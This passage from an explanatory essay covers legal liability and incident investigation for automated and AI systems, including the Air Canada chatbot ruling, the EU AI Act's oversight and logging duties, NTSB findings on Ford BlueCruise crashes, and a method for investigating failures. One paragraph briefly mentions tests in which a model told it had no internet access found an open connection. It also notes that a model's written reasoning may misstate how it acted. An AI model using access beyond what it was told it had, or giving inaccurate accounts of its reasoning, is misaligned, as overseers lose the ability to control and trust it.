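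This arrangement is fairer to the user in charge than Level 2 is to the driver. The user in charge has to stay awake, sober and able to drive, but doesn't have to notice a rare hazard that the automation missed. The immunity would not have helped a driver in McGee's position, because it applies only to features the government has authorised as self-driving.

Companies that break the conditions of their authorisation or licence face fines and can lose permission to operate. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, is a criminal offence, and senior managers can also be liable. The penalties are heavier if the offence contributes to a death or serious injury. An earlier Act, from 2018, requires the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself to compensate victims first and recover the money afterwards from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian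 therefore doesn't have to work out whether the error was in the software or in a remote operator's answer.

Most of the UK scheme depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and would bring forward a permit scheme for pilot driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026.

### A company's chatbot is the company

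A deployer can be liable for an automated system under ordinary law. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to another page on the site stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused his claim.

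In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be held liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

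Air Canada also pointed to the page on its website that stated the policy correctly. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. That reasoning rules out an argument many deployers would like to make, that the customer was the human in the loop. Moffatt decided to buy the ticket, but he had no duty to supervise Air Canada's software.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was tiny. It is persuasive mainly because its reasoning is so conventional. Claimants harmed by a government system may need different law, as those wrongly accused by Michigan's MiDAS did, but their cases raise similar basic questions about which organisation put the system in front of the public and what it did to make sure the answers were right.

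### What European law expects of the overseer

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that provides a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, and the company that deploys it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

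These duties fall on the organisations, not on the individual reviewer. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

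Htin objects that laws of this kind require somebody to oversee the AI but don't ensure that the person can do it. He argues that if nobody could reliably do the job, the law has in effect required a breach of duty. Articles 14 and 26 partly answer this objection because they cover authority and training, which nurses and caseworkers often lack. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum workload. A caseworker with 400 decisions to approve in an eight-hour shift could be competent, trained and authorised to refuse, and still have only 72 seconds for each file. Regulators and courts will probably have to decide whether such a caseworker has enough "support".

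The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The AI Act does not itself provide for compensation. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and products marketed earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

Victims may struggle to prove a defect in a system that even its developers don't fully understand. The directive makes courts presume a causal link, but only if the claimant faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. These conditions make the rule a little narrower than Htin describes. The manufacturer can also rebut the presumption. The directive covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of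 personal data, so the owner of the wrecked compressor could not use it, and neither could someone who lost money because a chatbot gave the wrong fare rules.

The directive handles shared fault differently from *Benavides*. If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the harm, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced, but the manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the third party. Under that rule, a court that found a defect would have held the manufacturer liable to the victims for the full $129 million in compensation rather than 33% of it.

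### SCHUFA and the nominal decision-maker

A company might try to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve each one. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A woman whose loan application failed asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but argued that only the lender had made a decision.

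Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, mostly with safeguards such as a right to human review. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

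The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the law's protection would otherwise have a gap. SCHUFA could refuse to explain its score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The court considered how much the person contributes to the decision, which is close to what the ResQu model measures. A loan officer who refuses everyone with a low score is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the officer's answer can be predicted almost entirely from the score. The court did not specify how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A lender could try to show that its staff often depart from the scores, but the example of the coin-tossing operator showed that disagreement alone doesn't prove that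 anyone looked at the case.

### Saying what the human is there to do

Each of these laws expects something different from the human. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often don't decide what they expect. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker worries that an algorithm lacks judgement and adds a person to supply it, assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. It may instead have the weaknesses of both, along with new problems such as automation bias.

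They cite a count of more than forty US government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. They recommend stating the person's role and then regulating the whole system so that the person can perform it. They distinguish nine kinds of role, and the right-hand column below applies each to the arrangements discussed so far.

| Role | Purpose | What the person would need |
|---|---|---|
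| Corrective | Catch errors, bias or unusual cases | Independent evidence, time and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Keep things safe when the system fails | Practice at taking over, and enough warning |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Access to the real reasons |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | Time to meet or listen to them |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Enough control to make that fair |
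| Stand-in | Represent other people or human values | Knowledge of whom or what they represent |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to be slow |
| Warm body | Keep a person in a job | Nothing beyond the job |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Knowledge of the system and its users |

The roles can conflict. A benefits caseworker needs enough time to read each file if the role is to catch errors, and enough time to talk to the claimant if it is to show respect. If the agency really just wants a signature on file, the caseworker's role is mainly accountability, but a law requiring "human review" would let the agency call it any of the others.

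Naming the human's role would also improve decisions about liability. Uber's safety driver had a corrective role, so a court could ask whether Uber had given the driver a reasonable chance to intervene, and whether the driver had used it. In Tempe the answer to both questions may have been no. The driver still bore the blame, which is a good reason for a law to require that the human's role involve more than that.

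Crootof and colleagues take no general position on whether people or algorithms should decide, partly because they disagree with one another about it. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of better regulation, where the rules cover the design, the people and the organisation together. Htin cites a US railway rule of this kind, which requires workers to learn the limits of automatic train control so that they don't rely on it too much. Writing such rules for each industry takes a long time. A general law like the AI Act can't easily specify the role of every radiologist and recruiter, but it could require each deployer to write that role down before putting the system into use.

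### Keeping operators liable, or moving liability to the designers

The best argument for operator liability is that it gives operators a reason to be careful at the only moment when care can still prevent the harm. For example, no designer could have put McGee's phone back in its holder for him. If drivers knew that the manufacturer would pay for every crash, some would probably reach for their phones more often. Tesla told the court that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", which is hard to dispute as a general principle.

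The threat of punishment can make people more careful only to the extent that they are able to be. A lawyer who fears a fine can look up the citations. A driver who fears prison can put the phone away, but will still be bad at spotting very rare hazards. Htin applies this argument to a doctor using an AI that detects patterns no human eye can see. A doctor asked to verify the AI's findings from the same image could not do so with any amount of effort. He concludes that liability should rest with the "cheapest cost avoider", the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's term for whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

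Calabresi's test places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which will often be the provider. Suppose that redesigning an AI system to show when it is unsure would cost its developer $1 million, and that 1,000 hospitals would otherwise each have to spend $10,000 on extra checking to get the same protection. The redesign would cost a tenth of the hospitals' combined $10 million. For invented citations, lawyers can prevent the harm at lower cost, at least for now, because they can check a case in minutes, while developers have spent years trying to stop their models from generating false information. The test therefore has to be applied to each precaution separately, because it doesn't favour designers or operators in general.

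Htin proposes that when an AI causes harm that nobody can explain, courts should presume the developer was negligent unless it proves that it followed a recognised risk standard. He prefers this to strict liability, which would make the developer pay however careful it had been and, he fears, discourage innovation. However, a developer can follow a standard's process and still choose a bad design. Ford's engineers, for example, could have documented every step in developing a timer that a glance of a fifth of a second would reset. Following a standard should count in a developer's favour, but courts should still be able to examine the design.

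Business groups warn that liability will make manufacturers abandon safety features altogether. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other associations in support of Tesla, argues that the verdict punishes the company for offering one helpful technology without adding every other. It adds that the missing features have drawbacks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for things that aren't a threat and be hit from behind.

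The trade-off is real, and Ford gave a similar reason for ignoring stationary vehicles at high speed. But it has little bearing on the other two alleged defects, because restricting Autopilot to suitable roads or monitoring the driver with a camera would not cause phantom braking. The prediction that lives will be lost is also correct only if the feature saves lives. Emergency braking probably does, but the evidence for partial automation is much weaker. If a manufacturer withdrew a convenience feature because it could not afford the liability for injuries, that might be the right result.

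Designers can be held liable without making operators immune, but dividing the damages between them can weaken the manufacturer's incentive to fix a design. Suppose a $60 million design change would prevent one crash with $129 million in damages. A company that expects to pay the full amount will make the change, but one that expects to pay only 33%, or about $43 million, saves money by leaving the design alone, because the driver is responsible for the rest. Punitive damages can restore the incentive, but unpredictably, and in Tesla's case the company is fighting hardest to reduce them. The EU's rule preserves the incentive more reliably because the manufacturer must pay the victim in full and then try to recover the driver's share from the driver, who usually has much less money.

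## What investigators should examine

A safety investigator has to find out what to change so that the same failure doesn't happen again. The investigator can do that without deciding who was at fault, whereas a court that divides damages has to decide who pays. In *The Role of Human Factors in Transport Accident Investigation*, Young (2024) gives the example of a head-on collision between two trains in Greece that killed 57 people in February 2023. The prime minister blamed "tragic human error", and several railway staff faced criminal charges. Young treats such an error as the starting point of an investigation, because somebody still has to explain how the two trains came to be on the same track.

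Assigning blame can hinder an investigation. Staff who expect punishment have a reason to say less, and investigators who have found a culprit may stop looking for other causes. US law helps keep investigation separate from blame by barring the use of the NTSB's conclusions in civil suits for damages.

Investigators still have to describe what people did. Young advises them to use neutral terms and avoid words such as "error" and "violation", which outsiders read as judgements. The NTSB doesn't go quite that far, since its probable causes for both BlueCruise crashes begin with the driver's "failure". If someone was drunk or malicious, the police can investigate separately. A company that investigates its own accident should likewise have different people run the disciplinary inquiry, and the manager who set the operator's workload should not lead either one.

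### Step one: establish which arrangement was running

Investigators can learn little from a product's name about who was in control when it failed. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, the Ford's BlueCruise system went from standby to off, back to standby, then to a mode that required hands on the wheel, and finally to hands-free within 27 seconds, according to the NTSB. The last change came 86 seconds before the crash. The driver told police only that the car was in "auto drive".

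Investigators should start with the specific decision that caused the harm. Using Baum and Laux's test, they should ask what would have happened if the person had done nothing. They should base the answer on the permissions and settings in force at the time and, if possible, confirm it by running an isolated copy of the system and withholding the human response.

Whether a person had control over the decision can depend on several details. An approval request might treat 30 seconds of silence as consent. A user might have ticked "always allow" weeks earlier, so an agent that normally asks permission no longer does. A stop button might be disconnected. A staff rota can show that someone was on duty, but not that they had any control.

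Investigators also need to put the records on a common clock. In Philadelphia, the police report put the crash at 3:20 a.m. and the car's data put it at 3:16. The NTSB had to align the timestamps of the data the car transmitted with those of the data stored on board. A four-minute error could make an approval appear to come after the action it authorised.

### Step two: preserve the records

Someone may need to switch the system off immediately to prevent more harm, but investigators need a copy of it before anyone repairs or updates it.

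| Record | What to save | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | The exact version, its settings and a working copy | Whether the failure recurs, and whether an update introduced it |
| Inputs | Raw sensor readings, files and prompts, including anything the software discarded | Whether the AI had the information it needed |
| Outputs | Scores and warnings as well as the final answer | Whether the fault lay in the AI or in the threshold applied to its score |
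| What the person saw | A screen recording, or the interface version and data needed to redraw the screen | Whether contrary evidence was visible |
| Timings | The time of each event and the error of each clock | How long anyone had to act |
| Approvals and overrides | Who responded, when, and what options they had | Whether the person was checking |
| Remote-assistance exchanges | The question, the images sent, the delay, the answer and the software's next step | Whether a wrong answer or its handling caused the harm, as with Waymo's school bus in Austin |
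| Configuration changes | Changes to thresholds, permissions, equipment and staffing over the previous months | Which earlier decisions made the failure likely |

Some of these records disappear quickly. Many systems overwrite old logs, and a provider that runs a model on its own servers may replace it without keeping the old version available. If a model can give different outputs for the same input, investigators need its sampling settings and should repeat the test many times, because a single successful rerun proves very little.

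Evidence about people can also be lost quickly. Young notes that investigators have little structured guidance on which human-factors evidence to collect at the scene, so what they collect depends largely on their experience. If an accident happens in the early hours, they should ask about shifts and sleep. If someone may have failed to see something, they should record the lighting and the view before these change. They should also interview key witnesses early, ideally before anyone else does, because each retelling can alter a memory.

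### What the BlueCruise inquiry recovered

The NTSB had several overlapping sources of data for each crash. "Telematics" in the table means data the car sent wirelessly to Ford.

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, pedals and steering for the last 5 seconds | The same |
| Driver-monitoring module | Gaze direction for the last 5 seconds, and one image of the driver | The same |
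| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Sensor data for the last 2 seconds, and six small images of the road from before and after impact |
| Telematics on driving mode and speed | About 10 minutes of the trip, ending 5.5 minutes before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematics on driver alerts | Alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash | An alert 26 seconds before the crash |
| NTSB interview with the driver | Declined through a lawyer | None |

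Investigators could check one source against another because the records overlapped. The airbag and driver-monitoring modules both showed that nobody braked. Separate entries in the airbag module showed that automatic emergency braking was switched on and that the car had not requested it. Without both entries, investigators could not have told whether the driver had disabled the braking or the system had not detected a hazard.

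Investigators could also use data to correct what people said. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph, but the car recorded 72.4 mph. Drivers often misjudge their speed, so the difference doesn't mean she lied.

Older kinds of evidence still mattered. Neither the San Antonio driver nor the motorist who avoided the stopped Honda remembered seeing its lights. The NTSB's laboratory found a stretched filament in one of the car's rear bulbs. Filaments stretch when a hot, lit bulb is suddenly jolted, so at least one brake or parking light was on when the Ford hit the Honda.

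In the Philadelphia crash, the car's software had classified the driver as looking at the road, yet a camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone. The most useful investigative step was to recreate the scene at a Ford facility with a comparable car and a volunteer of similar height. Investigators adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the one from the crash, had the volunteer copy the driver's posture, and observed how the software classified the volunteer's gaze.

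In comparison tests, when the volunteer looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone there, the software classed him as looking at the instruments. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, it classed him as looking through the windshield. When he held an upright phone but looked at markers just below the windshield, it still classified his gaze correctly. The software could therefore distinguish the windshield from the dashboard, but could not tell whether he was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

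The test used one person, three inches taller than the driver, in a stationary car. It proves that the software could make this mistake, but does not establish how often it does or that the driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded only that the design "would have permitted" her to use the phone without an alert.

Some of the missing evidence should have been recorded. Ford suggested that the BlueCruise module in San Antonio recorded nothing because it lost power, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB never found the reason. Other evidence was missing because Ford had not designed the car to record it. The Philadelphia car, for example, logged a request for a collision warning but not whether the driver received one. No module recorded whether the feature that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit was on.

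Investigators also depended on Ford to retrieve and decrypt much of the data, using a tool that wasn't on sale. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. This dependence is uncomfortable because the company that holds the evidence also designed the system under investigation. A hospital or factory has much less power than a federal agency to demand such help, so it should secure access to logs in the purchase contract.

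### Duties to keep records and report incidents

US federal regulations specify what a car's crash recorder must capture, but they don't require any data about partial automation. NHTSA amended them in 2024 to extend the recording from 5 seconds to 20, but didn't add this requirement. The NTSB had asked for such data in 2017. NHTSA later planned a first step towards requiring it, then dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB repeated its request in March 2026, asking for a record of whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. By the NTSB's account, the EU already requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

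NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Since June 2025, they have had five days from learning of a crash to report it. A company can't report a crash it doesn't know about, and Ford's telematics did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The car in Philadelphia did place an automatic emergency call, which included its speed and the airbag deployment, but not that BlueCruise had been on.

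Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties, like those on human oversight, have been postponed to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

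Article 12 leaves the contents of the log fairly open, with a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. That list includes the identity of the people who verified each match. A log for another kind of system could comply without showing what the reviewer saw or how long they looked, which are often the facts an investigator needs most. Keeping logs for six months could also be too short. In the compressor accident, the maintenance department had changed the bearing "some months" earlier.

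Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should take effect on the same delayed dates as those duties.

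Investigators need additional records for software agents because agents use other tools and can take many steps before anyone notices a problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into system factors (such as how the developer trained the model), contextual factors (such as the tools and information the agent encountered), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). The paper proposes giving investigators activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools, including their versions and known errors. Developers and deployers could include this evidence in their incident reports or keep it and supply it on request.

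The Irregular tests illustrate why investigators need all three kinds. An activity log would include the prompt telling the model that it had no internet access, but investigators would need the test environment's change log to find out who had left the connection open. Agent logs can contain private messages and trade secrets, so a developer has legitimate reasons not to publish them. Giving an independent investigator confidential access would address much of that concern. Investigators should treat a model's written reasoning with caution, because it may not accurately describe how the model arrived at an action.

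### Questions when the AI replaced the operator

If no person could approve or stop the action, the investigator has to look at decisions made earlier.

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Was the event within the system's stated operating limits, and did anything enforce them? | Manuals, contracts, settings and the conditions at the time |
| Did the training data include this condition? | Dataset records and a count of comparable cases |
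| Did the tests cover it? | Test plans, results for each condition and a new test on the saved copy |
| Had it failed this way before? | Fault reports, complaints, near misses and other customers' records |
| Who approved its release, and what did they know? | Meeting minutes, sign-offs, lists of unresolved faults and recorded objections |
| Did its permissions exceed what the task required? | Access settings and the request that led someone to grant them |
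| Who was monitoring it, and what would have alerted them? | Alert rules, audit results and a trial with a known fault |
| What was the fallback, and which situations did its designers have in mind? | Design documents, hazard analyses and the log of what happened |

Investigators should check whether the system enforced its stated limits. Ford's map listed the Philadelphia road at its usual 55 mph, not the work zone's 45 mph, and BlueCruise still allowed hands-free driving there. Investigators should ask who decided that the driver would have to notice the difference.

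Test results need a breakdown by condition, because a high overall score can hide a condition that the testers barely tried. Suppose a system passes all $n$ independent tests of one condition. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Thirty perfect results are therefore consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%, and it takes about 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1%. None of the tests used the compressor's new bearing, so they gave no information about it, no matter how many thousands of readings from the old bearing the AI had classified correctly.

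Investigators should check for earlier failures, which can change what they need to find out. If nobody had seen the problem before, the main question is whether someone should have anticipated it. If customers had reported it repeatedly, investigators should find out who received the reports and why the system was still running. The relevant records may be outside the organisation. The school district in Austin, for example, counted Waymo's violations itself.

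Investigators should examine the release approval as closely as the software. The person who signed it may have seen only a summary, or may have approved the system on the condition that an operator would be present. If someone later removed the operator without getting a new approval, the removal is a separate human root cause.

### Questions when a person was involved

These questions apply to people in the loop and people on the loop, including remote assistants. Investigators should ask them in addition to the earlier questions about the AI, because a person's involvement doesn't explain why the AI was wrong.

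| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| What could the person see? | A reconstruction of the screen and surroundings from where they sat |
| How long did they have? | The time from the first visible sign to the last moment when acting would have worked, compared with the time a proper check takes |
| What had they learned to do? | Course content and practice with realistic failures, not just a certificate of attendance |
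| What else were they doing? | Rotas, queues, alarm counts and messages |
| Could they refuse or stop the AI? | Access rights, written rules and what happened to others who did |
| How often had the AI been right before? | Its outputs compared with what happened, in the shifts this person worked |
| Would comparable people have done the same? | Colleagues' decisions in similar cases, and trials with the same information |

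Investigators should examine how the AI had performed for the operator involved. Nineteen false alarms in a month might explain why an operator ignored an alarm, but a vendor's benchmark accuracy figure doesn't.

Comparing the person with their peers is a good protection against hindsight if investigators give colleagues the same screen and the same amount of time, mix the case in with ordinary ones, and conceal the outcome. If eight of ten colleagues also miss the fault, individual carelessness is much less likely to be the full explanation, even though ten people are a small sample (the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 44% to 97%).

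The trial gives stronger evidence when colleagues miss the fault than when they catch it. Colleagues who know they are in a trial will expect something to go wrong, and people detect hazards much better when they expect them. If most of them still miss the fault, the original operator probably had little chance of catching it. Even if most of them catch it, the operator may have faced a harder task, in the ninth hour of an uneventful shift.

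Investigators can use interviews to learn what the records don't show. Young describes the cognitive interview, a method from psychology in which the interviewer builds rapport and then uses several techniques to help a witness remember. In a safety investigation, the interviewer should also make clear that the purpose is not to assign blame. Researchers have tested the method mainly in criminal investigations, so its value in safety work is plausible but less well established.

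Young also warns against using a label as an explanation. Attributing an accident to "loss of situation awareness" only restates that the person did not know what was happening. "Automation bias" can be misused in the same way. The investigator still has to find out what the person knew about the AI, how much time or effort checking would have taken, and why relying on it seemed sensible at the time.

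### Four conditions for effective oversight

The answers to these questions should show whether the person could have done the job. Investigators can judge this by the four conditions that Chiodo and colleagues cite. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives these conditions from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

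The first is causal power, which means the person must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. How much power the person needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing an AI's recommendations on university applicants may only need to be able to disregard them.

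Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about matters such as what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the job itself undermines this condition. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. A bonus for keeping the machines running could weaken that intention without making anyone malicious.

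The questions in the table match these conditions fairly well. Authority and time determine causal power. What the person could see, their training and their experience with the AI determine epistemic access, and workload affects self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't rule out bad intentions, but that satisfying work might make good ones more likely. An investigator who finds a bored or indifferent reviewer should therefore examine the job too.

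Sterz and colleagues also claim that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. This seems to imply that an operator who lacked one of them wasn't responsible for missing the fault, which is reasonable if the stop button was disconnected but not in every case. The Philadelphia driver had less self-control at the moment of the crash because she had been drinking, and she was responsible for that. An investigator who finds a missing condition should ask who removed it, since it may have been the person who lacked it.

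People's own sense of responsibility also seems to depend on whether they had a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An operator who says "there was nothing I could do" may therefore be giving useful information about their authority, which the investigator can check against the access settings.

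### Five categories to check for gaps

The two sets of questions could still miss something. Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human-in-the-loop systems into five categories, which work well as a final check:

- the machine components, such as wrong outputs or unexpected inputs;
- the process and workflow, such as too little time, power or support;
- the interface between human and machine, such as a confusing screen or poor training;
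- the human component, such as fatigue, bias or fear of speaking up;
- outside circumstances, such as unreasonable laws, workplace demands or public expectations.

Chiodo and colleagues apply the categories to the 2018 Uber crash and find a failure in each one. The machine failed because its software had no way to classify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. They count the late warning and the unrealistic demands on the operator as workflow failures, the chance to watch a video at the wheel as an interface failure, and the operator's inattention as a human failure. They put the law's failure to hold Uber accountable in the fifth category.

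The last entry describes what happened after the crash, so it can't be a cause. Investigators should record consequences like this in a separate part of the file. For this category, they should look for pressures that existed before the crash, such as a deadline from investors or a rule that required a human signature but no real check.

Chiodo and colleagues developed the categories from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, then compared them with the research literature. They don't claim that the examples in each category are complete. The categories are most useful when an investigation has no findings in one of them. If it has four findings about the operator and none about the interface, either the interface was fine or nobody examined it, and the investigators should record which.

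The way the person and the machine shared the work suggests where investigators should look hardest. If the person could only stop the machine, Chiodo and colleagues expect fatigue, automation bias and reluctance to intervene to be particular risks. If the person made a single decision at the end, a poor interface becomes a critical risk. In a long exchange, small biases can accumulate and roles can become unclear. They also warn that many interactions can look like thorough oversight even when none of them changes much.

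### Looking at control instead of one root

Investigators can use CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, to examine how failures combined rather than just list them. CAST treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. The controllers are the people, organisations and software that should have kept it there. Each controller issues instructions, receives feedback, and acts on a model of the process it controls. A controller can work as intended and still do serious harm if its model is outdated.

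A CAST analysis begins with the events, the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it. Investigators then draw the control structure, a diagram of who controlled what and what feedback they received. For each controller, they ask what it did, what information it had and why the action made sense in context. Finally, they look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes in practice, and recommend improvements.

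In the compressor accident, an investigator looking for a single root cause might stop at the buyer who told nobody about the new bearing. An investigator using CAST would also ask how the buyer could have known that the AI depended on the type of bearing. The purchasing department controlled which parts entered the plant, the model's maintainers controlled which machines the AI could recognise, and no information passed between them. Both departments might have followed their procedures, and replacing the buyer would not get them to share information.

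CAST takes longer than tracing a simple chain of causes, and two teams may draw the control structure differently. It also has no obvious stopping point, since every controller has another one above it. Young reports that few accident investigators have adopted other systems methods, such as Accimap and FRAM, and that investigators tend to prefer familiar tools such as fault trees. Researchers have often tested Accimap by applying it to a finished accident report. Testing any systems method this way can't show that it would have led the original investigators to better evidence.

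Asking "why?" a few times may be enough for a minor incident. The extra work of a systems analysis is easier to justify when several organisations were involved or no single component explains the failure.

### Why retraining is a weak fix on its own

Retraining the operator addresses only a lack of knowledge. It can't put a missing vibration trace on the screen or give the operator time to watch forty machines. It also has no effect on the next person to take the job unless somebody trains them too. It is still an attractive recommendation because it is cheap, quick and hard to object to.

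Young recommends addressing causes further back in the system and regards new procedures and warnings as "sticking plasters". In one of his examples, a lookout in north-west England did not warn track workers about an approaching train. Investigators found problems with the design of the task and the equipment, and aimed their recommendations at those rather than at the lookout. Young also cautions against responding to an accident by automating the person out of the loop, which may only replace one kind of failure with another.

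Retraining the model has a similar weakness. Adding readings from the new bearing to the training data would probably have prevented this accident, but the next change of supplier could create the same gap. Retraining can also make the model worse at something it used to do well. A developer should therefore test the new version on the original failure, on similar cases that weren't in the new training data, and on a broad sample of older cases.

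A safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fault can be worth more than training the operator. Suppose an operator notices 20% of the faults that the AI misses, and a course raises that to 40%. The operator still misses 60%. If the plant also installs an independent vibration switch that works 99% of the time, only 0.6% get past both. This assumes that the switch and the operator fail independently, which would be wrong if both relied on the same sensor.

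A US standard for emergency braking, for example, will require most new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Above that speed, up to about 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the point where a car at 62 mph would have to brake to avoid a crash, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to research the NTSB cites, that would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. The standard doesn't guarantee this benefit, because it doesn't specify how much a faster car must slow down.

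Not every technical fix is strong. One method that Sterz and colleagues describe lets an AI give a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the AI acts alone, and if it has several, a person chooses. In some tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate. But that probability is normally guaranteed only if new cases resemble those used to calibrate the system, so the AI could still have given the single answer "normal" for the compressor's unfamiliar bearing.

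Retraining is often part of the right response. If colleagues with better training usually catch the fault, the operator needs the same training, and an AI with no data on a bearing the plant now uses needs that data. Investigators should also specify in their recommendation how the next gap will be found, who is responsible for acting on it, and when someone will check that the fix worked.

### Both sets of questions applied to the compressor

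In version A, the AI could stop the compressor with nobody present, while in version B an operator had to decide whether to stop it. The AI made the same mistake in both versions, so investigators of either one need the left-hand column. Investigators of version B also need the right-hand column.

| The AI and the decisions behind it | The operator in version B |
|---|---|
| **Operating limits:** Did the supplier's documents name the bearing types the AI could handle? Compare them with the purchase order for the new bearing. | **View:** Could the operator open the vibration trace, or see only the word "normal"? Redraw the screen as it was that night. |
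| **Training data:** Did the data include any readings from the new bearing? Count them. | **Time:** When did the trace first look abnormal, and when was it too late to stop the machine? The trace had been climbing for six hours. |
| **Testing:** Did the engineer test the AI on this compressor after the change? Run the saved model on readings from the new bearing. | **Training:** Had the operator practised recognising a fault that the AI missed? Look at the exercises, not the certificate. |
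| **Earlier failures:** Had the AI missed faults on other machines with this bearing? Ask the supplier and its other customers. | **Workload:** How many of the forty machines needed attention that night? Count the alarms and other tasks. |
| **Release:** Did whoever approved the AI know which bearings the tests had covered? In version A, did they also approve leaving the building unstaffed? | **Authority:** Could the operator stop a machine that the screen called normal? Find out what happened the last time somebody did. |
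| **Permissions:** In version A, was the AI's connection to the stop circuit live? In version B, confirm that there was none. | **The AI's record:** How often had "normal" been right on this operator's shifts? Compare the outputs with maintenance records. |
| **Monitoring:** Who compared the AI's outputs with the condition of the machines, and how often? Check whether a change of parts triggered a review. | **Comparable people:** Would other operators have stopped the machine? Give them the same screen among ordinary cases, without revealing the outcome. |
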